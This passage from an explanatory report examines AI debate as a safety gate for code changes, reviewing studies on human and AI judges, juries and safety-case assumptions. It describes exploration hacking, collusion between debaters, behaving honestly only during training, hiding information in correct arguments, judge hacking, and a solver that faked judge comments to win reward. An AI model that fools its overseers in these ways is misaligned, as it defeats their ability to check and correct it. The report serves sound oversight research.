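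Debate trusts the debaters to play honestly during training. A model might instead avoid certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a challenger might never raise a type of objection that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep the proposer fixed and train the challenger further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer probably wasn't holding back. But the developer learns little from this test if the challenger is holding back too.

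**No collusion.** Buhl and colleagues mention collusion between the AI and the model that stands in for the human judge. Collusion between the debaters is a similar danger. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so a challenger that lets a false argument pass gives up reward. Training should discourage collusion for this reason, but only if it has worked as the first claim says. In this safety case, both debaters are part of the same AI system, so a hidden flaw that serves one's goals may also serve the other's.

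**The same behaviour in use as in training.** An AI might be honest only while it believes it is in training. Under the safety case, training therefore continues while the AI is in use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the AI at regular intervals. This works only if no great harm can happen between rounds of retraining.

**Tolerable errors.** Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions before the next retraining, and 0.1% of them are wrong. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the AI would choose those ten errors to do as much damage as possible. The developer then has to show that ten such errors would be acceptable. In the archive program, one harmful change is enough to break the safety claim, so this kind of safety case can't support the claim unless other safeguards catch the remaining errors.

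The safety case adds a stricter check for the finished research paper. The developers hold several debates about it and use it only if it passes all of them. This helps against random errors, but much less against a flaw that no debater can find or that every judge overlooks.

| What debate relies on | How someone can test it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The rules favour the true answer | Check the proof by machine, and reward debaters for defending false answers to questions with known answers | False answers win in these tests |
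| Training has reached honest play | Train one debater further while the other stays fixed | The fixed debater's reward drops |
| The debaters do not collude | Plant flaws, and compare with a challenger from a different developer | The usual challenger misses flaws that the other one reports |
| Behaviour in use matches training | Keep debating real outputs, and have people examine a sample | The error rate rises, but only for errors that someone can detect |
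| Occasional errors are tolerable | Work out the worst harm that the permitted errors could do together | Possibly only after an accident |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. They left some evidence blank, including the evidence that real arguments are stable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case tracks possible harms throughout a system's life. The criticism applies to trust lists too. The table above shows what the argument for debate needs, but someone still has to start from the possible harms and check whether the argument covers them.

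### A correct verdict and a safe interaction

Even if every assumption holds and the verdict is right, the judge has still read arguments that an untrusted AI chose. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, point out that many different arguments can support the same correct verdict. A debater can therefore choose which true statements to make, and how to frame and order them, to pursue a second aim without hurting its chances of winning.

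A mathematical proof shows that the proposer in doubly-efficient debate can convey information unrelated to the question while the verdict stays correct. The rules have to tolerate small deviations in the proposer's estimates, because measurements of human judgement are never exact, and the proposer can use those deviations to do this. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

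The researchers also propose a partial remedy, in which the challenger looks for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This gives the verifier more work and limits only the strategy they studied. They don't claim it stops a debater from conveying other information.

The result is a theoretical model and doesn't show that current AI systems do this, but it does distinguish the safety of a program change from the safety of the debate process. A debate might correctly establish that a change to the archive program is safe, while the arguments also persuade the judge to trust the same AI more readily next time. To claim that the whole process is safe, we would also have to assume that nothing the debaters write can do harm except through its effect on the verdict. The trust manifest should therefore also record who reads the arguments, which other AI systems receive them, and what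 those readers can do.

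## What debate trusts: the judge

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. For the archive program, that question might be whether one line of code turns a particular stored name into a location outside the chosen folder. A real judge may make a mistake or may not want to answer correctly.

### Honesty and competence

The safety claim for debate therefore needs two assumptions about the judge:

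- C₁: the judge tries to reach the right verdict and isn't secretly helping a debater;
- C₂: the judge reaches the right verdict at least a stated share of the time, whatever arguments the debaters choose.

A human judge could violate C₁ because of a bribe, or because a deadline is close and a verdict of "safe" would end the work. An AI judge could violate it because it shares the goals of an untrusted debater, which is more plausible if both come from the same family of models. As with the trusted model in AI control, good test results are weak evidence of honesty. A trust manifest should at least record who trained or employs the judge, and what the judge gains from each verdict.

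Nearly all the experiments on debate concern C₂.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of questions. If its errors are random, taking the majority of three independent verdicts reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. If the errors come from a misunderstanding, asking again doesn't help, because the judge gives the same wrong answer to the same question every time.

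An untrusted debater can also look for such questions. There are usually many ways to argue for a false claim, and each may lead to a different final question. If there are 300 of these questions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, the chance that at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A debater who knew the judge's weaknesses could then win with about 95% of its false claims, even though a test on random questions would correctly put the judge's error rate at 1%.

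For example, a judge might believe that only forward slashes separate folders. A debater that knows this can defend a flaw that depends on backslashes. The opponent may find the flaw and explain it correctly, but the judge will still reject the objection.

Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in a 2026 theoretical paper that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. This account of their paper comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who tested the idea in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

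### How well people judge debates

Experiments between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. Debate did best when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most wrong verdicts came from poor debating by the side with the right answer, especially badly chosen quotations. Debate helped less when the judge could see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) traced 11 of the 12 wrong verdicts it examined on a logic task to the judge's logical errors, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training the debaters.

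Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They analysed judgements from 507 people on ten science and technology topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that scientists have, or have never, captured an image of a black hole. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half of the people held the false belief.

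Each person then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic. In the main experiment, they then read a debate about the two statements between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy wrote three turns of at most 100 words.

Of the 92 participants in this experiment, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .028).

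Another 80 people went through *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The AI argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

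An accuracy of 57.6% is far from reliable. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, and with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. The debate group finished only about 9 points above the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrects more mistakes than it causes, but a gate that relied on one such judge would be wrong about two times in five.

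More confident judges are somewhat more likely to be right. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more after the debate were right 75% of the time. A gate that accepted only their verdicts would leave more than 70% of cases undecided.

The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. The questions were about facts and did not require the long chains of reasoning that questions about code often need. The debaters had not trained against these judges, so the results show how well people judge ordinary arguments, not the most misleading ones a debater could find.

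### Persuasion when both sides speak

An equally persuasive opponent might cancel out the advantage a persuasive AI has when it speaks alone, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when only one side uses manipulative rhetoric.

The researchers gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story. Two AIs accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: drawing attention early to a favourable piece of information, using a logical fallacy, adding jargon, or writing at greater length. The researchers assigned each tactic to the correct side in some debates and to the incorrect side in others.

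On average, the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four seemed to help, by 7 to 11 points, but there were too few participants to confirm the effect of any one tactic. A shift of 8.6 points would be enough to cancel the advantage over guessing that Carro and colleagues found for human judges.

The effect may be smaller in a typical debate, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept only tactics that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's text unchanged when they added a tactic, so the opponent had no chance to point it out. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever tactics work, and could adapt its rhetoric to a particular judge.

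Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a manipulative tactic. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. An opponent who exposes manipulation might therefore protect the judge, but this experiment did not test that.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two of the four mystery stories, so those two may have been easier.

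People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Asking judges to name the evidence for their verdict might therefore help them reach the right one, although people who reason well may just be more likely to mention evidence.

### AI judges with and without a critic

Human judges are too slow for a gate that handles thousands of changes a day, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues gave their questions to several models:

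| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Is the change statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes (*p* = .028) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes (*p* = .044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No (*p* = .068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

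The debate improved people's accuracy the most, but most of the models were much more accurate than people both before and after it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models had little to learn because they had seen the relevant facts in training. The models would not have that advantage when judging a new piece of code.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief, to see whether a debate would correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following instructions.

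Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a task much closer to checking code. One AI attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with its solution. A weaker model, the judge, could see the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check the solution by machine. They compared this debate with consultancy, in which the solver defended its solution without a critic.

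They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

| Solver and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
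|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, which may be chance | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, which may be chance | 67% and 53% |

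In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A gate needs this kind of improvement because approving a wrong solution is a false acceptance.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version with added maths problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

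In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who relies on such a judge is also relying on the critic. These critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions. A critic that deliberately endorsed a harmful change might well convince the judge to accept it.

### What debaters learn when they train against a judge

Carro, Liu, Elasky and their colleagues studied debaters that had not trained against the judges. An AI that trains against a judge can learn which arguments work on that judge, whether or not they are true. This can lead to *reward hacking*, which means earning rewards by exploiting mistakes in how a developer assigns them instead of by doing the task well.

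In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right, and its verdicts determined the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

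When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed near their initial accuracy for much longer than without one. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The 2-point gain is modest, but the solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

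This result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues tested limits of up to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a short limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw properly.

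They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to very short answers. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but they did not train their debaters.

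In a similar experiment by another team, the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic spoke last, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it once the solver could no longer reply. The solver's answers still became more accurate, so a training method can improve an AI even while its judge gets worse. A worsening judge is a bigger problem for a gate, because the gate acts on the judge's verdicts.

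A solver that fools the judge causes false acceptances at the gate, while a critic that fools it causes false rejections. Giving the critic the last word would therefore be safer, but if the critic objects to everything, the judge can no longer learn anything from its objections.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. It improved slowly, whereas a critic trained only to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. An honest and capable debater can therefore still lose because of the judge.

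### Juries

A jury can reduce random errors. If each of three jurors is right with probability *p* and they err independently, their majority is right with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For *p* = 58%, this gives about 62%. Carro and colleagues found almost the same accuracy when they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined each group's verdicts. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident members, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result in any of the human experiments.

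If jurors made independent errors and were each right 58% of the time, a jury would need about 200 members for its majority to be right 99% of the time.

A larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict when most people fall for the same argument, and an untrusted debater would look for such arguments. If each juror has only a 40% chance of being right about a misleading debate, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%.

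Discussion does not solve this problem either. When people in Carro and colleagues' study talked for 3 to 10 minutes after a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Both figures are low because the researchers had given some of the copies false beliefs. In panels where most members had started with the right belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Members with the minority view often gave in, even when they were right.

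Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. This supports the idea that diversity helps, but the judges also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not be the reason. Expanding panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, as AI models often do. A jury of similar models therefore takes several times as much compute as one judge and provides almost no extra safety.

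Jurors in a gate should vote before they see each other's opinions. When they disagree, the gate should reject the change or pass it to a person.

### How to test a judge before relying on it

A test of a judge for the archive program could work as follows:

1. Collect changes with known answers, some harmless and some with planted flaws, that resemble the changes the gate will receive.
2. Record the judge's verdicts without a debate, after hearing only one side, and after a full debate.
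3. Repeat the debates with the debaters on opposite sides, and with the speaking order reversed.
4. Use debaters that have trained to win, including when they defend the wrong answer.
5. Put the same questions to the judge several times, and sort the errors by type.

Testers need the verdicts without a debate to measure how much the debate adds. GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time with a debate, but it was already right 85% of the time without one. A tester who had only the first figure might have credited all of it to debate.

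Having the debaters swap sides shows whether the judge favors the true answer or the better debater. The tester should also vary the speaking order within each question, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

Repeating questions helps distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The tester should report the false acceptance rate for the worst type of flaw as well as the average. Following Elasky and colleagues, the tester should also measure whether the critic spots flaws better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

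Training debaters is expensive. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper first step by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and favouring those that a weaker judge found most convincing. On programming problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

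The full method costs about $500 per question for the debaters' output alone, and the main results come from only 28 questions. It also misses some of what training would reveal, because it only selects among arguments the model already produces, while training can develop new tricks. A judge that fails this test is not ready to be used in a gate, and one that passes still needs to be tested against trained debaters.

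To show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of flawed changes, a judge would have to reject 299 out of 299 flawed changes in a test, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws and arguments like those in the test.

### Questions without known answers

Developers need debate most for questions whose answers nobody knows, but they can't measure how often the judge is right on those questions. They have to assume that it is as accurate on them as on test questions with known answers.

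There are good reasons to doubt this. Questions with known answers are usually ones that people can already check. In mathematics, a debater can point to a wrong step, but Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective areas. A judge's verdicts could also get worse during training without anyone noticing, as happened with the solver that had no critic.

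Researchers can get closer to the real situation by choosing questions that experts can answer but the judge can't. If the judge reaches the experts' answers after a debate, debate can close the gap between a layperson and an expert. This approach, known as *sandwiching*, is probably the best available, but it can't show that debate would close the gap between an expert and an AI that knows more than any expert.

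Developers can also keep every verdict and compare it with what people discover later. If someone finds a flaw in the archive program a year after a judge approved the program, developers have one more question with a known answer. This method misses flaws that nobody discovers, which may be the ones the debaters hid best.

### The five questions applied to the judge

The untrusted AI writes most of what the judge reads, and it may be able to practise on its own copy of an AI judge. Even if the judge is a person, the AI could train against a model that imitates human verdicts and learn tricks that work on many people.

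A wrong verdict looks the same as a right one, though there may be indirect warning signs. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, as the solver without a critic learned to fool the judge, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Developers could watch for such changes, but a long explanation can also be wrong.

The judge's competence is easier to test than its honesty, because planted flaws and machine-checkable problems have known answers.

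A second judge who reads the same debate is a weak check, since the arguments that misled the first judge may also mislead the second. A check that doesn't depend on the debate is better. If a debater claims that a certain archive makes the program write outside its folder, a tester can have the program unpack that archive in a sandbox and see where the files go. This test can confirm a real flaw regardless of who argued better, but it can't confirm that a program has no flaws.

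Developers can replace an AI judge quickly, and they can teach a human judge about a specific mistake, such as forgetting backslashes. Rechecking past verdicts takes longer. A better judge can reread the stored debates, but if the challenger overlooked a flaw or kept quiet about it, the transcript won't reveal it. To find such flaws, the developers would have to hold new debates about every change the old judge approved, preferably with a different challenger.
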